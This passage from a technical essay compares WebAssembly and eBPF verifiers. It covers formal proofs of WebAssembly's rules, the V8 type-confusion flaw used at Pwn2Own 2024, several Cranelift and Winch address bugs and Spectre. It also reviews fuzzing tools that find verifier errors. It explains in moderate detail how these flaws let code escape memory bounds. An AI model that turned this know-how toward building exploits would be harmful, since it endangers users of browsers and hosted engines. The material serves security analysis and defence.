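The validator reads a function once, from the first instruction to the last. It keeps one list of the types on the stack and another of the blocks still open. It does not need to know the values.

The function in the following example declares a 32-bit integer result and adds two numbers. The faulty variant differs only in step 2, where it pushes a floating-point number.

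| Step | What the instruction does | Types on the stack | Types in the faulty variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pushes the integer 1 | integer | integer |
| 2 | Pushes the integer 2 (faulty variant: the floating-point number 2.0) | integer, integer | integer, floating-point |
| 3 | Removes two integers and pushes their sum | integer | the validator rejects the function |

The correct version ends with one integer on the stack, as the function declares, so the validator accepts it. The validator rejects the faulty variant because step 3 requires an integer on top of the stack, and the top value is a floating-point number. It would also reject a version without step 2, because the stack would hold only one value at step 3.

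These checks matter because the compiled program usually has no such stack. The validator's record shows which instruction produces each value and which uses it, so the compiler can put values directly into processor registers. If the validator let through an addition with only one operand, the compiler would have no correct register to read the other from.

The block rules can also reject harmless code. Suppose the function pushes 1 and then opens a block that pushes 2 and adds. Both numbers would be available at run time, but a block that takes no values starts with an empty stack during validation. The addition therefore has only one of its two operands, and the validator rejects the function. Moving the first instruction into the block fixes this.

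Firefox's fast compiler validates code and generates machine code in the same pass, so validation adds little delay. Rossberg and colleagues also let an engine postpone validating a function until the program first calls it. A module that contains an invalid function can then run, which is safe as long as the engine validates each function before running it.

### Code that never runs

After an unconditional jump, the remaining instructions in the same block cannot run. If the validator applied the ordinary rules to them, it would reject some of the code that simple compilers produce. To translate a + b, a compiler can emit the code for a, then the code for b, then an addition. If b always ends in an error, it leaves no value behind, and the addition has too few operands. The compiler would have to detect every such case and adjust the code.

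WebAssembly's rules instead let the stack after an unconditional jump hold whatever the next instructions need, but they still check the types of any values those instructions push. *Mechanising and Verifying the WebAssembly Specification* (Watt, 2018) gives two short examples that begin after such a jump.

| Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|
| Push the integer 1 | Push the integer 1 |
| | Push the floating-point number 0 |
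| Add two integers | Add two integers |
| Discard the result | Discard the result |

Neither addition would ever run. The validator accepts the first version because the integer 1 is on top of the stack and it can treat the unknown value below as another integer. It rejects the second because the value on top is known to be a floating-point number, and the addition needs an integer there.

To handle this in one pass, a validator needs types that WebAssembly itself does not have. Watt's checker uses one symbol for a stack whose lower part is unknown and another for a single value of unknown type. Such a value can come from the instruction `select`, which takes two operands of the same type and keeps one. If both operands come from the unknown part of the stack, the type of the result stays open until a later instruction uses it.

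Relaxing the check on dead code could be dangerous if the validator were wrong about which code is dead. In 1999 Sun's Java verifier accepted instructions without checking them because it missed a path to them. WebAssembly's validator is safer here because branches lead only to the start of a loop or the end of a block, so no branch from elsewhere can land between an unconditional jump and the end of its block. At the end of the block, the validator goes back to the types that the block declared.

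### Where the remaining work went

| Task | Java and eBPF | WebAssembly's first version |
|---|---|---|
| Paths that meet | Java's older verifier merges their types; eBPF's follows each path separately | Each path must match the block's declared type |
| Loops | Java's older verifier repeats the check until the types settle; eBPF's simulates each iteration | The validator visits the loop once |
| Variables without a value | Both verifiers track them | Local variables start at zero |
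| Memory bounds | eBPF's verifier proves them in advance; Java's virtual machine checks array indexes at run time | The engine enforces them at run time |
| Endless programs | eBPF's verifier rejects them; Java's does not | The host must stop them |

The engine also checks some function calls. A module can keep functions in a table and choose one by number while it runs. The validator cannot determine in advance which function the program will choose, so the call includes the expected type. The engine stops the program if the chosen function has a different type or if the number lies outside the table.

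Testing every memory access at run time would slow programs down, but engines can avoid most of the slowdown. In the first version of WebAssembly, the engine computes an address by adding a fixed offset in the instruction to a number from the stack. Both have 32 bits, so the sum is always less than 8 GiB (2^33 bytes). On a 64-bit machine, the engine can reserve 8 GiB of addresses for the module and mark everything beyond the module's actual memory as inaccessible. The processor then catches out-of-bounds accesses, so the machine code needs no separate test.

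This works only if the compiler keeps the upper half of the register that holds the number at zero. Otherwise, a valid module can reach memory outside its own. Cranelift, the compiler in the stand-alone engine Wasmtime, has had address errors with this effect. The design therefore simplifies the validator but not the whole trusted computing base, since memory safety now depends more on the JIT compiler.

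### Errors in the draft rules

Rossberg and colleagues listed a proof of soundness among the contributions of their 2017 draft. Watt, at the University of Cambridge, found that no full proof was available, on paper or by machine. Watt therefore translated the rules into Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The rules took about 700 lines and the whole project about 11,000.

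The proof has two parts. Preservation means each step of a valid program leaves it in a state that still has the expected type. Progress means a valid program that has neither finished nor trapped can always take another step. Together they exclude undefined behaviour. The draft did not satisfy progress, and Watt described the counterexample as trivial in the slides for the talk *Mechanising WebAssembly*.

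Watt reported three main errors:

- A trap should pass out through every enclosing block and function call until the whole program stops. The draft's rules did not always allow this, so a program could get stuck partway.
- The type rule for the return instruction was wrong, so a return outside any function call could still count as well typed. Watt and a member of the working group modelled several repairs before they settled on one.
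- The rules for host functions, which the browser or another host supplies to the module, were too weak. A host function could obey them and still make a valid program crash. The working group rewrote that part of the specification.

Some of these errors made the type system unsound as written, but Watt does not report that they led any engine to accept a dangerous module. For example, an engine that stops the program at a trap avoids the first error even if the rules don't describe the stop correctly. The error about host functions is closer to the flaws in real verifiers, since some eBPF flaws also came from wrong assumptions about functions outside the program.

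Watt, Rao and colleagues record in *Two Mechanisations of WebAssembly 1.0* that the working group fixed the bugs before it published the specification. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets Web standards, adopted WebAssembly 1.0 in 2019. Sun, by contrast, was still repairing gaps in Java's rules for class loaders after millions of people had begun to run applets. Formal rules let WebAssembly's designers find such errors earlier, when they were easier to fix, although the proof came from an outsider.

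### One source for the rules

WebAssembly's designers require a precise description of each new feature before they add it to the standard. According to *Bringing the WebAssembly standard up to speed with SpecTec*, authors had to write this description three times, as formal rules, as prose and as code for the official reference interpreter. The researchers who maintain the machine-checked proofs then had to translate the rules again by hand. By March 2025, their proofs covered most of WebAssembly 2.0, but the working group had already accepted many newer features.

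SpecTec replaces most of this copying. Authors write the rules once in a purpose-built language, and the tool generates the mathematical notation, the prose and definitions for the proof assistant Rocq. The community group that develops WebAssembly adopted it in March 2025, according to *SpecTec has been adopted* (Rossberg, 2025). SpecTec can also run the algorithm from which it produces the prose. When its developers ran WebAssembly's official tests this way, all the applicable ones passed. They also found many errors in the old hand-written prose. Rossberg stressed that the tool uses no AI, and considers AI unsuitable when accuracy is the goal.

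In March 2025 the tool had three gaps that matter for a validator:

- It ran only the rules for execution and still relied on the older reference interpreter for validation. The successful test run was therefore no evidence that the generated validation rules were right.
- The soundness proof built on its output covered only WebAssembly 1.0.
- Authors still wrote the sections on numeric operations by hand.

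The developers had also begun work on generating tests from the rules. These tests could cover every combination of types and operands for an instruction, and they would check the engines, which the soundness proof does not cover.

WebAssembly 3.0, released in September 2025, was the first version its editors produced with SpecTec. Version 3.0 also had a much larger type system, which made the rules harder to write correctly.

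### Types for objects

In the first version of WebAssembly, a module could handle only numbers. It could store a C program's data in its own memory and use numbers as addresses, but could not hold a reference to an object that the engine managed. This made WebAssembly a poor fit for languages with garbage collection, which frees unused objects automatically. Browsers already had good garbage collectors, but only JavaScript could use them.

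WebAssembly 3.0 lets a module declare structures and arrays that the engine creates and later frees. Rossberg's (2025) release announcement lists Java, OCaml, Scala, Kotlin, Scheme and Dart as languages that use the feature. The type system now includes references to particular structures, types that refer to themselves, and subtyping, which lets a program use a value of a more specific type where a more general one is expected.

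Types have also replaced some run-time checks. If the validator knows the exact layout of a structure, the engine can read one of its fields without a separate test. A new instruction calls a function through a typed reference without checking the function's type or a table's bounds at run time. Types also keep structures from passing between threads, as Raad, Kokologiannakis and colleagues explain in *A Formal Account of the Wasm 3.0 Concurrency Model*.

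These changes bring WebAssembly closer to Java. If a module treats a number as an object reference, or one structure as another, the engine may have no further test to stop it. Version 3.0 keeps the raw memory of the first version but also allows 64-bit addresses for it. A 64-bit address can point far beyond an 8 GiB reservation, so the engine cannot rely on the reservation alone.

### A type with two meanings

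Engines implemented garbage-collected types before WebAssembly 3.0 added them to the standard in September 2025. In March 2024, Manfred Paul, who had earlier found two of the eBPF flaws, used a flaw in these types to win at the Pwn2Own contest. The flaw affected Google's Chrome and Microsoft's Edge, which both use the V8 engine.

Paul (2024), in *CVE-2024-2887*, traces the flaw to how V8 counts the types a module declares. A module lists them in its type section, and V8 numbers them from 0. Normally a structure may refer only to structures listed before it. Two structures that refer to each other, such as a folder that lists files and a file that points to its folder, must go into a recursive group. The group counts as one entry in the section, however many types it contains.

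V8 allowed 1,000,000 types, which should have been numbered 0 to 999,999. It used larger numbers for its own built-in types. The code that read the section made two tests, but neither covered a single type that followed a large group. The example below uses a limit of 10 instead of 1,000,000.

| What V8 reads | What it tests | Outcome | Numbers it assigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The length of the section: 2 entries | Are there at most 10 entries? | Passes | none |
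| Entry 1: a group of 10 types | Would the group bring the total above 10? | Passes | 0 to 9 |
| Entry 2: a single type | Nothing | | 10 |

V8 already used the number 10 for a built-in type. When the module created a structure of its own type 10, V8 found that type in the module's list and accepted the instruction. Other parts of V8 treated the number as the built-in type.

The confusion mattered for casts, which convert a reference to a more specific type. V8 normally tests the object at run time, but it skips the test if the types alone show that the cast must succeed. Because V8 had the wrong type for the structure, it could skip a test that would have failed, and the program could then treat an object of one type as another. The Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Google Chrome WASM Improper Input Validation Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2024) says that a victim only had to visit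 a malicious page or open a malicious file.

The V8 flaw resembles two from earlier systems. In 1996 Java virtual machines confused two classes with the same name, much as V8 confused two types with the same number. The eBPF flaw CVE-2022-23222 arose when developers added new pointer types without updating an old list. V8's developers noticed that recursive groups had made their first test insufficient and added a second, but the second test protected only the types inside a group.

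### Whether the larger type system brought the flaws

CVE-2024-2887 resulted directly from WebAssembly's larger type system and could not have occurred in this form in WebAssembly 1.0. In that version, each entry in the type section declared exactly one function type, so limiting the number of entries also limited the number of types. Version 1.0 also had no structures to misidentify or cast between.

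But one flaw cannot show that validators have become less reliable overall. That would require counting false acceptances before and after engines added these types, and estimating how many people were looking for such flaws in each period. Recently added code is an obvious place for Pwn2Own contestants to search.

There is also little evidence about how good the earlier validators were. For the 2018 paper, Watt compiled randomly generated C programs to WebAssembly, ran them through several major engines and found no errors in the engines. Because the compiler was designed to produce valid modules, the test could show that engines ran valid code correctly but was very unlikely to reveal a validator that accepted invalid code.

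V8's developers applied the limit of 1,000,000 in two places when it was needed in three, a mistake that had little to do with the theory of subtyping or recursive types. Both the limit and the scheme for numbering built-in types were choices made for V8, so a soundness proof of WebAssembly's rules could not have revealed the collision. Tests generated from those rules would probably have missed it too, unless someone deliberately made them exceed the limit.

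The evidence is stronger for a narrower claim, that the larger type system made mistakes more serious. Rossberg lists the removal of run-time checks as a benefit of the larger system, but removing a check is safe only if the engine has the right type. In V8's case, the engine omitted a cast test that would have caught the confusion.

### The barriers behind the validator

The type confusion did not give Paul control of the whole browser. V8 keeps the objects that JavaScript and WebAssembly programs use in a reserved region of memory called the V8 sandbox. References between these objects can only point inside the region, so a program that forges them cannot use them to reach the rest of the process's memory. V8 keeps more sensitive data, such as its records of running WebAssembly modules, out of such a program's reach.

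Paul needed a second flaw to get past this barrier. A JavaScript program can view a block of raw bytes, called a buffer, through an array that starts partway into it. V8 calculates the space available to the array by subtracting the starting offset from the buffer's length. If the offset is larger than the length, the answer should be 0. V8's optimising compiler included a test for this case with one kind of resizable buffer but not with the kind that threads can share.

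With a length of 16 and an offset of 24, the result should be 0, but without the test the subtraction wraps around to 2^64 − 8. A bounds check based on that number allows almost any access. Shared buffers of this kind can grow but never shrink, so an ordinary program could not move the end of the buffer below the array's start, which may explain why the test was missing. But the sandbox has to hold even after an attacker has altered the objects inside it, including the stored offset, and the compiled code relied on that offset being valid.

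By combining both flaws, Paul could run machine code in Chrome's renderer, the process that handles web page content. Chrome uses the operating system to restrict what this process can do, and Paul's account does not include a way around those restrictions. According to the Zero Day Initiative's advisory, the attacker's code ran "at low integrity", a Windows setting that prevents a process from changing most of the user's files.

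These barriers explain much of the difference in harm between the three systems. An eBPF program runs inside the kernel, where one false acceptance could give an ordinary user root. Java applets shared memory with the security manager that was supposed to restrain them. A malicious WebAssembly module in Chrome has to get past the validator, then the V8 sandbox, then the limits on the renderer.

Rossberg and colleagues had argued in 2017 that WebAssembly's design made it safe to run untrusted modules in the same address space as other code. They contrasted it with Native Client, Google's earlier system for running machine code on the Web, which Chrome put in a separate process. Native Client programs could not call JavaScript and get an immediate result, a restriction WebAssembly's designers wanted to avoid. Chrome now confines JavaScript and WebAssembly together in the renderer, so they can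 still call each other directly. The WebAssembly standard does not provide the renderer's protection, so a company that runs customers' modules on its own servers has to add a second barrier itself.

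## Safe bytecode turned into unsafe machine code

A verifier proves that bytecode is safe, so it protects the machine only if the compiler preserves every property the proof relied on. WebAssembly's proof relies on fairly few. Its validator does not track the values of numbers, so if the compiler gets a division wrong, the module computes a wrong answer but stays inside its own memory. Compiler errors in addresses, types or jumps can let the module access memory outside its own.

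Cranelift, Wasmtime's default compiler, has made both kinds of mistake. GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Wasmtime package* lists a flaw from 2022 that gave wrong results on 64-bit ARM processors when a program divided by certain constants. The two flaws below were far more serious and affected addresses on x86-64, the processor family of Intel and AMD.

### A copied sign bit

A 64-bit register that holds a module's 32-bit address must have zeros in its upper half. NVD's *CVE-2021-32629* describes how Cranelift sometimes filled that half with copies of the sign bit.

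The cause was a combination of two shortcuts. An x86-64 processor clears the upper half of a register whenever it performs a 32-bit addition, so Cranelift left out the instruction that would clear it again. The second shortcut involved values that the compiler saves on the stack and reloads later, which it does when a function needs more values than the processor has registers. When Cranelift reloaded a 32-bit value, it copied the sign bit into the upper half of the register, which is harmless unless something uses that half, as the first shortcut did.

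Suppose a program adds two numbers and uses the sum, 4,294,967,280, as an address. This is 16 less than 2^32, so its sign bit is 1.

| Step | What the machine code does | Value in the 64-bit register |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adds two 32-bit numbers | 4,294,967,280 |
| 2 | Saves the sum on the stack and reuses the register | (another value) |
| 3 | Reloads the sum and copies its sign bit | −16 |
| 4 | Adds the register to the start of the module's memory | an address 16 bytes before the start |

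The eBPF verifier made a similar mistake about constants in CVE-2017-16995, but there the error was in the verifier's record, not in the machine code. The Cranelift error let a module reach up to 2 GiB before the start of its memory. The harm depended on what the engine had placed there. If the engine had reserved that range as inaccessible addresses, the processor would stop the access.

The faulty code entered Cranelift in September 2020 and became the default in version 0.73. Fastly, a company that runs customers' WebAssembly modules on its servers, credits its own developers with finding the flaw after a report from Javier Cabrera Arteaga of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology. Updating the compiler did not correct the machine code it had already produced, so Fastly recompiled every customer's module. It reported that no affected module had served a customer's request.

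### Addresses with three bits too many

Programs often find an item in an array by multiplying its position by the item's size. If each item takes 8 bytes, the compiler does this by shifting the position left by three bits. WebAssembly does the shift in 32 bits and drops any higher bits. It then adds the instruction's fixed offset, which gives an address of at most 33 bits.

An x86-64 processor can do the multiplication, the addition and the memory access in one instruction, which Cranelift used to save time. But the processor multiplies in 64 bits and keeps the three high bits that WebAssembly would have dropped. The result is a 35-bit address where WebAssembly defines a 33-bit one, according to *GHSA-ff4p-7xrq-q5r8* (2023), the entry for this flaw (CVE-2023-26489) in OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software.

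The table shows the address for four positions, before the fixed offset.

| Position | Address under WebAssembly's rules | Address in the faulty machine code |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 40 |
| 536,870,912 (2^29) | 0 | 4,294,967,296 (4 GiB) |
| 1,073,741,824 (2^30) | 0 | 8,589,934,592 (8 GiB) |
| 4,294,967,295 (2^32 − 1) | 4,294,967,288 | 34,359,738,360 (8 bytes less than 32 GiB) |

By default Wasmtime protected the first 6 GiB from the start of the module's memory. That is enough for any 32-bit address plus an offset of up to 2 GiB. In the second row, the faulty access lands inside the protected region, so the program stops with an error although it should have read byte 0. In the third and fourth rows the access lands beyond it. The largest offset in OSV's calculation is 2,147,483,644, which brings the furthest reachable address to

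34,359,738,360 + 2,147,483,644 = 36,507,222,004,

or 12 bytes less than 34 GiB. A malicious module could therefore read and write whatever lay between 6 and 34 GiB from the start of its memory. This could be another customer's module or the program that runs the engine.

The flaw scored 9.9 out of 10 for severity. It was hard to detect afterwards because an access that hit unused addresses looked like an ordinary out-of-bounds error. The developers fixed Cranelift by deleting the translation rules that produced the combined instruction. The machine code now uses three instructions instead of one, which copy the position, shift the copy in 32 bits and then read the memory.

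Users who could not update had two main alternatives. They could make the engine explicitly check every memory access, which can greatly slow a module down, according to OSV. Or they could enlarge each module's protected region to 64 GiB, which limits how many modules can run at once.

### Wasmtime's advisories in 2025 and 2026

Wasmtime's developers announced four security releases between July and November 2025 and rated the worst flaw in each as low. Volosatovs (2025) announced the first release in *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2025-07-18*, and Crichton (2025) announced the last in *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2025-11-11*. GitLab summarises three of the year's flaws, none of them in a compiler.

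In January 2026 Wasmtime's developers fixed an error in how Cranelift compiled an instruction that copies the sign of one number to another. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-24116* (2026), the machine code could load 8 more bytes than it needed. Under some settings this crashed the engine, but a module could not see the extra bytes without a second flaw.

On 9 April 2026, Wasmtime's developers published twelve security advisories at once. That was three times the total for 2025, according to *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) from the Bytecode Alliance, the organisation behind Wasmtime. A user, Flavio Castelli, came across one of the twelve flaws in ordinary use. The Wasmtime team found the other eleven with tools based on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.

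The team, which included people from Mozilla, Akamai, F5 and the University of California, San Diego, built a system of AI agents that read Wasmtime's code for errors and then tried to reproduce each suspected flaw with a working demonstration. The search lasted three weeks. Most of its results came in the first week, and it found no new security flaws after the second.

| Where the eleven flaws lay | Number | Rated critical |
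|---|---|---|
| Winch, a newer compiler that Wasmtime does not use by default | 4 | 1 |
| Cranelift | 2 | 1 |
| Passing of text between components of a program | 3 | 0 |
| Other parts of the engine | 2 | 0 |

Six of the eleven were in compilers. The team had its agents search mainly the compilers and the runtime code where the programming language's safety checks are switched off, so the table partly reflects where they looked.

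The critical flaw in Cranelift, CVE-2026-34971, affected 64-bit ARM processors. GCVE's *GHSA-JHXM-H53P-JM7W* (2026) explains that the machine code calculated an address twice, once for the bounds check and once for the memory access. One of Cranelift's translation rules tested the size of a shift incorrectly, so the second calculation could give a different address. A module could pass the check with a harmless address and then access another one anywhere in the engine's memory. The flaw appeared only with 64-bit WebAssembly memory, which Wasmtime allows by default, and only if the user had switched off protections against speculative execution.

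The critical flaw in Winch also let a module reach memory outside its own, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-34987* (2026). Two less serious Winch flaws show how a compiler can get a type wrong even after the validator has assigned it correctly. Winch keeps its own record of each value's type, and it recorded one instruction's 32-bit result as 64-bit and another's 64-bit result as 32-bit.

Wasmtime's developers had already tested their compilers heavily with automatically generated programs, but mostly to check that valid operations gave the right results. The tests rarely checked that invalid operations stopped with an error, which the developers found much harder to test. The tests also did not run continuously on ARM processors, because the Google service that Wasmtime used did not offer them. The Bytecode Alliance does not know whether continuous testing on ARM would have found the ARM flaws.

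Cranelift still had serious errors after the April search. vuln.today's *Wasmtime*, a page that collects vulnerability records, lists two more critical flaws under 23 October 2026 but does not say who found them. In the first, on ARM, a branch that chooses among more than roughly 256,000 targets could send execution to code chosen by an attacker. The validator had correctly enforced the rule that a WebAssembly branch can lead only to an enclosing block, but the compiled code broke it. The affected versions go back to 2020, so the April search had missed the flaw.

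In the second, the numbers Cranelift assigns to values could overflow in a very large function, causing the compiler to use one value in place of another. This resembles V8's confusion of two types with the same number. Both flaws appear only in unusually large programs, which ordinary tests rarely include.

### JIT compilers for eBPF

A wrong arithmetic result is more dangerous in eBPF than in WebAssembly because the eBPF verifier relies on correct arithmetic when it allows memory accesses without run-time checks. In the earlier example, the verifier allowed the read because masking the index with AND 7 keeps it between 0 and 7. If the JIT compiler mistranslated the mask, the program could read outside the array with no run-time check to stop it.

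Linux has a separate JIT compiler for each processor family, and processors differ in small ways that can make the verifier's records wrong. In eBPF, a 32-bit operation always clears the upper half of the register. x86-64 processors do the same, but 64-bit RISC-V processors fill the upper half with copies of the result's sign bit.

If a 32-bit addition produces 4,294,967,295, the verifier records that number, but a RISC-V register would hold −1 unless the JIT compiler added instructions to clear the upper half. Clearing it every time would waste time, so the verifier identifies which results need it and passes that information to the compiler. The compiler's correctness then depends on a second analysis by the verifier, in addition to the one that proved the program safe.

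Chen and colleagues found fewer flaws in the JIT compilers than in the runtime, but this may partly be because JIT errors are hard to detect. They cite earlier work that used formal methods (mathematical techniques for proving programs correct) to find subtle translation errors that depended on the processor. Ordinary testing is less suited to finding such errors. Chen and colleagues also examined how Syzkaller, the testing tool behind syzbot, performed on Linux 5.10. It reached code in the JIT compilers, but the faults it found were concentrated in a small part of the runtime. A wrong number in a register often causes no crash, so a tool that looks for crashes can run the faulty code and miss the error.

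### Paths that the processor only guesses

Even a perfect translation leaves a gap between the code that was checked and what the processor does, because modern processors do not run machine code strictly in order. When a processor reaches a conditional jump, the result of the test may not be available yet, for example because a number is still being loaded from memory. The processor then predicts which way the jump will go and runs the instructions on that path in advance. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results and takes the other path.

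However, any memory the discarded instructions read stays in the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. A program can work out which addresses are in the cache by timing later reads. If a discarded instruction used a secret byte to choose which address to read, the timing reveals the byte. These attacks became widely known in 2018 as Spectre.

This undermines the verifier's reasoning about branches. Suppose a program tests whether r1 is at most 7 and then reads the byte at that position in an 8-byte array. On the path where the test succeeds, the verifier records that r1 is between 0 and 7 and accepts the read. If r1 is 4,000 but the processor predicts that the test will succeed, it reads byte 4,000 before the test is resolved. The verifier's proof is still correct, because the read never happens under the rules of eBPF, but the program can disclose the kernel's memory.

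Linux deals with this in programs from users it does not fully trust. When such a program adds a number to a pointer, the verifier inserts a few instructions that turn the number into 0 if it is beyond the limit. These instructions use only arithmetic, so the processor has no jump to guess. The limit comes from the verifier's record, so an error in that record makes the protection wrong too.

Branches that the verifier has proved impossible needed separate treatment. Suppose a register holds a pointer if c is 0 and an ordinary number otherwise, and the program reads through the register only after testing again that c is 0. The verifier can prove that the program never reads through the number. But the processor predicts each jump separately, and two predictions can combine into the path that the verifier ruled out. For a time the verifier skipped such paths, because they cannot occur under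 the rules of eBPF. It now checks them too in these users' programs, so it has more states to check.

Wasmtime also adds protections against Spectre by default. These happened to prevent CVE-2026-34971 as well, because Cranelift never produced the faulty kind of memory access while they were on. A user who switched them off for speed would have been exposed to a flaw that nobody yet knew about.

### Checking the translation

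Engine developers can take the compiler out of the trusted computing base by checking its output. A second program reads the finished machine code and rejects it unless it can confirm a simple property, for example that every memory access adds a number below 2^32 to the start address of the module's memory. This checker must be correct, but it can be much smaller than the compiler, and it covers errors from every stage of compilation. It also adds work for each module and occasionally rejects safe machine code. This approach is harder to apply to eBPF, because the checker would have to repeat the verifier's range analysis on each processor's machine code.

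Another approach is to prove the compiler's translation rules correct. Each rule replaces a pattern of operations with machine instructions, and a solver (a program that searches for values satisfying a set of equations) looks for an input on which the two give different results. For the faulty rule of 2023, the solver could return the position 2^29, for which one gives 0 and the other 4,294,967,296. If no such input exists, the rule is correct for every input, which no number of tests can show. Each rule is proved only once, ahead of time, so the proofs add no delay when users load a module.

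The table compares what the two methods can be expected to catch. Only the proof of the 2026 rule is a reported result.

| Flaw | Check of the machine code | Proof of the translation rules |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong quotients on ARM (2022) | No, because the module stays in its own memory | Yes |
| Copied sign bit (CVE-2021-32629) | Yes | No, if the proof assumes that reloading a value preserves the whole register |
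| 35-bit address (CVE-2023-26489) | Yes | Yes |
| Two addresses for one access (CVE-2026-34971) | Yes, if the checker can match each access to its bounds test | Yes |

Before the April search, researchers had proved Cranelift's translation rules correct and published the work at peer-reviewed conferences. But the faulty rule behind CVE-2026-34971 entered Cranelift with Wasmtime 32.0.0, and nobody had updated the mathematical model to include that version's changes. When the team updated the model, it exposed the same error that the AI agents had found. The Bytecode Alliance now plans to store the proof with Wasmtime's code and run it automatically on every change to the rules.

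Proving that the whole compiler always produces code that stays inside the module's memory would give a still stronger guarantee. The proof would include the reloading of registers and the numbering of values, which proofs of single rules leave out. Developers would have to update it whenever any stage of the compiler changed, and it would cover only the compiler.

Five of the eleven flaws that the agents found in April were elsewhere in the engine, as was the most serious flaw fixed in Wasmtime's release of 21 May 2026. *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-05-21* (Crichton, 2026) rated its severity high. The flaw let a module get around a ban on writing to files by opening a file in a way that empties it.

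## Testing and proving the verifiers

Testers usually look for kernel faults by fuzzing, which means running huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes and failed internal checks. A false acceptance may cause neither. If the verifier records that a register holds 0 when it holds 1, the program may still finish normally, and the tester sees no sign of the error. According to slides from a 2024 session of the Linux Plumbers Conference, a yearly meeting of Linux developers, fuzzers struggle to find such errors "because verifier bypasses are typically silent".

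A tester therefore needs an oracle, an independent way to tell whether the verifier's answer was right. In 1997 the Kimera group wrote a second Java verifier and compared the two. Nobody has a complete second statement of eBPF's rules to compare the kernel with, so eBPF testing tools run the programs the verifier accepts and look for signs that it was wrong.

### Making a false acceptance visible

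Google's Buzzer generates programs that string together random arithmetic instructions and use the result as an offset into a map. If the verifier accepts a program that then writes outside the map, the verifier must have miscalculated a value's range. Lopez Jaimez (2024), in *Lessons from the buzz*, says such a tool was needed because the verifier was large, at about 20,000 lines, and had to track so much at every point of a program. Chen and colleagues note that Buzzer generates only socket filters, uses only the simplest kind of map and supports few kernel functions. The 2024 slides credit this kind of fuzzing with finding two vulnerabilities.

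*Finding Correctness Bugs in eBPF Verifier* (2024) describes BVF, which uses a wider range of evidence to find verifier bugs. BVF generates programs with the structure of real ones, so that more of them pass the verifier. Any error that a program causes at run time after passing is evidence of a verifier bug. BVF looks for illegal memory accesses by the program and for errors inside the kernel functions that it calls. A stray read often returns bytes without a visible error, so BVF adds checks that report bad addresses. It found 11 previously unknown vulnerabilities in eBPF, six of them critical errors in the verifier, although Syzkaller and Buzzer had already tested the same code intensively.

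BVF still misses a wrong record that the program puts to no dangerous use. Sun and Su (2024), in *Validating the eBPF Verifier via State Embedding*, found a way to expose the wrong record itself:

1. They run a program that the verifier has accepted and note the values that its registers hold.
2. They build a second program, which is the first one plus a test of whether a register equals the value they saw. If the test succeeds, the program goes on to an instruction that the verifier always forbids.
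3. They submit the second program. The test did succeed in a real run, so a correct verifier must consider that path and reject the program. If it accepts, its record has left out a value that occurs.

One error they found was that when a program stored a negative constant in an 8-byte stack slot, the verifier first converted it to an unsigned 32-bit number, which lost the sign.

| Step | What the second program does | Value at run time | Verifier's record |
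|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stores −1 in a stack slot and loads it into r1 | −1 | 4,294,967,295 |
| 2 | Sets r2 to 1 if r1 is negative, otherwise to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Multiplies r1 by r2 and puts the result in r9 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | Runs a forbidden instruction if r9 is −1 | the test succeeds | the test cannot succeed |

The verifier never examined the forbidden instruction, so it accepted the program. Step 3 packs two registers into one, because a separate test for every observed value would make the verifier follow many more paths. The original program stayed inside its stack and finished normally, so a tool that detects only damage would have missed it. The mistake mirrors CVE-2017-16995, in which the verifier copied a sign bit but the processor did not.

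Within a month the method exposed 15 previously unknown errors in the verifier, and developers had fixed ten of them by the time Sun and Su published. Two of the 15 allowed users with limited eBPF rights to become root, and one of those two had been in the kernel for four years. The method can only test values that occur in a run, so an error that needs an unusual number stays hidden until the generator produces that number.

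Paul Chaignon, a developer at Isovalent, proposed in 2025 to build a similar check into the kernel. When the check is on, the verifier saves its records at the points where it might prune a path. The interpreter or the compiled code then compares the actual values with these records and issues a warning if one falls outside them. Any fuzzer that runs accepted programs could use these warnings without building a second program. The proposal covered only numbers, not pointers, and the slides for the talk, *Fuzzing the Verifier with a Test Oracle* (Linux Plumbers Conference, 2025), leave several questions open.

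| Tool | Sign that the verifier was wrong | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| Buzzer | An accepted program writes outside a map | 2 vulnerabilities by 2024, for fuzzers of this kind |
| BVF | An accepted program makes an illegal access or causes an error in a kernel function | 11 vulnerabilities, 6 of them in the verifier |
| State embedding | The verifier overlooks a path that a real run has taken | 15 verifier errors in one month |
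| In-kernel check | A value falls outside the saved record | None yet; a proposal |

The teams counted different things, so these figures can't be used to rank the methods. But BVF and state embedding found serious faults in code that older tools had already run many times, which suggests that those tools needed a way to recognize errors, not more test programs.

### What coverage figures hide

Fuzzing teams often measure progress by coverage, the share of the code that their tests have run. Chen and colleagues ran Syzkaller on Linux 5.10 for 72 hours to see how informative coverage is for eBPF. Syzkaller executed about 140 million test programs, and nearly all the growth in coverage came in the first ten hours.

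| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of the verifier's main file that ran | 47% |
| Share of the file for tristate numbers that ran | 74% |
| Tests that reached new code | 4,165 |
| Of these, tests that tried to load an eBPF program | 642 |
| Of these, tests whose program the verifier accepted | 368 |
| Faults found in the verifier or the JIT compilers | 0 |

A test in Syzkaller is a sequence of calls to the kernel, and most sequences never load an eBPF program. Of the 642 that did, 91 per cent used one of two program types. The accepted programs exercised 1,513 blocks of code in the verifier's main file. Of those blocks, 29 per cent were reached by only one program type, and none by more than three. The rules that apply only to packet processing at the network card or to tracing therefore went almost untested.

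The only crashes occurred when one thread closed the ring buffer while another was still using it. Syzkaller triggered them about 290 times. Chen and colleagues collected 514 known eBPF flaws for the same kernel version, many of them in the verifier.

Even a block of code that runs often may contain an undetected error. Linux 5.10 contained CVE-2021-3490, in which the verifier did not update its 32-bit ranges after operations such as AND. Checking any program with a 64-bit AND runs that code, so it counts as covered, but the error appears only for certain combinations of known and unknown bits. Chen and colleagues warn that they tested one kernel with one configuration and that a longer run might find more.

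Another fuzzer, *BRF* (2023), generates complete C programs and compiles them, so far more of them pass the verifier and reach the kernel functions behind it. Chen and colleagues compared three fuzzers and rated *BRF* the best for testing the runtime. They judged that none of the three fully covers any class of verifier error.

### Proving the kernel's arithmetic with Agni

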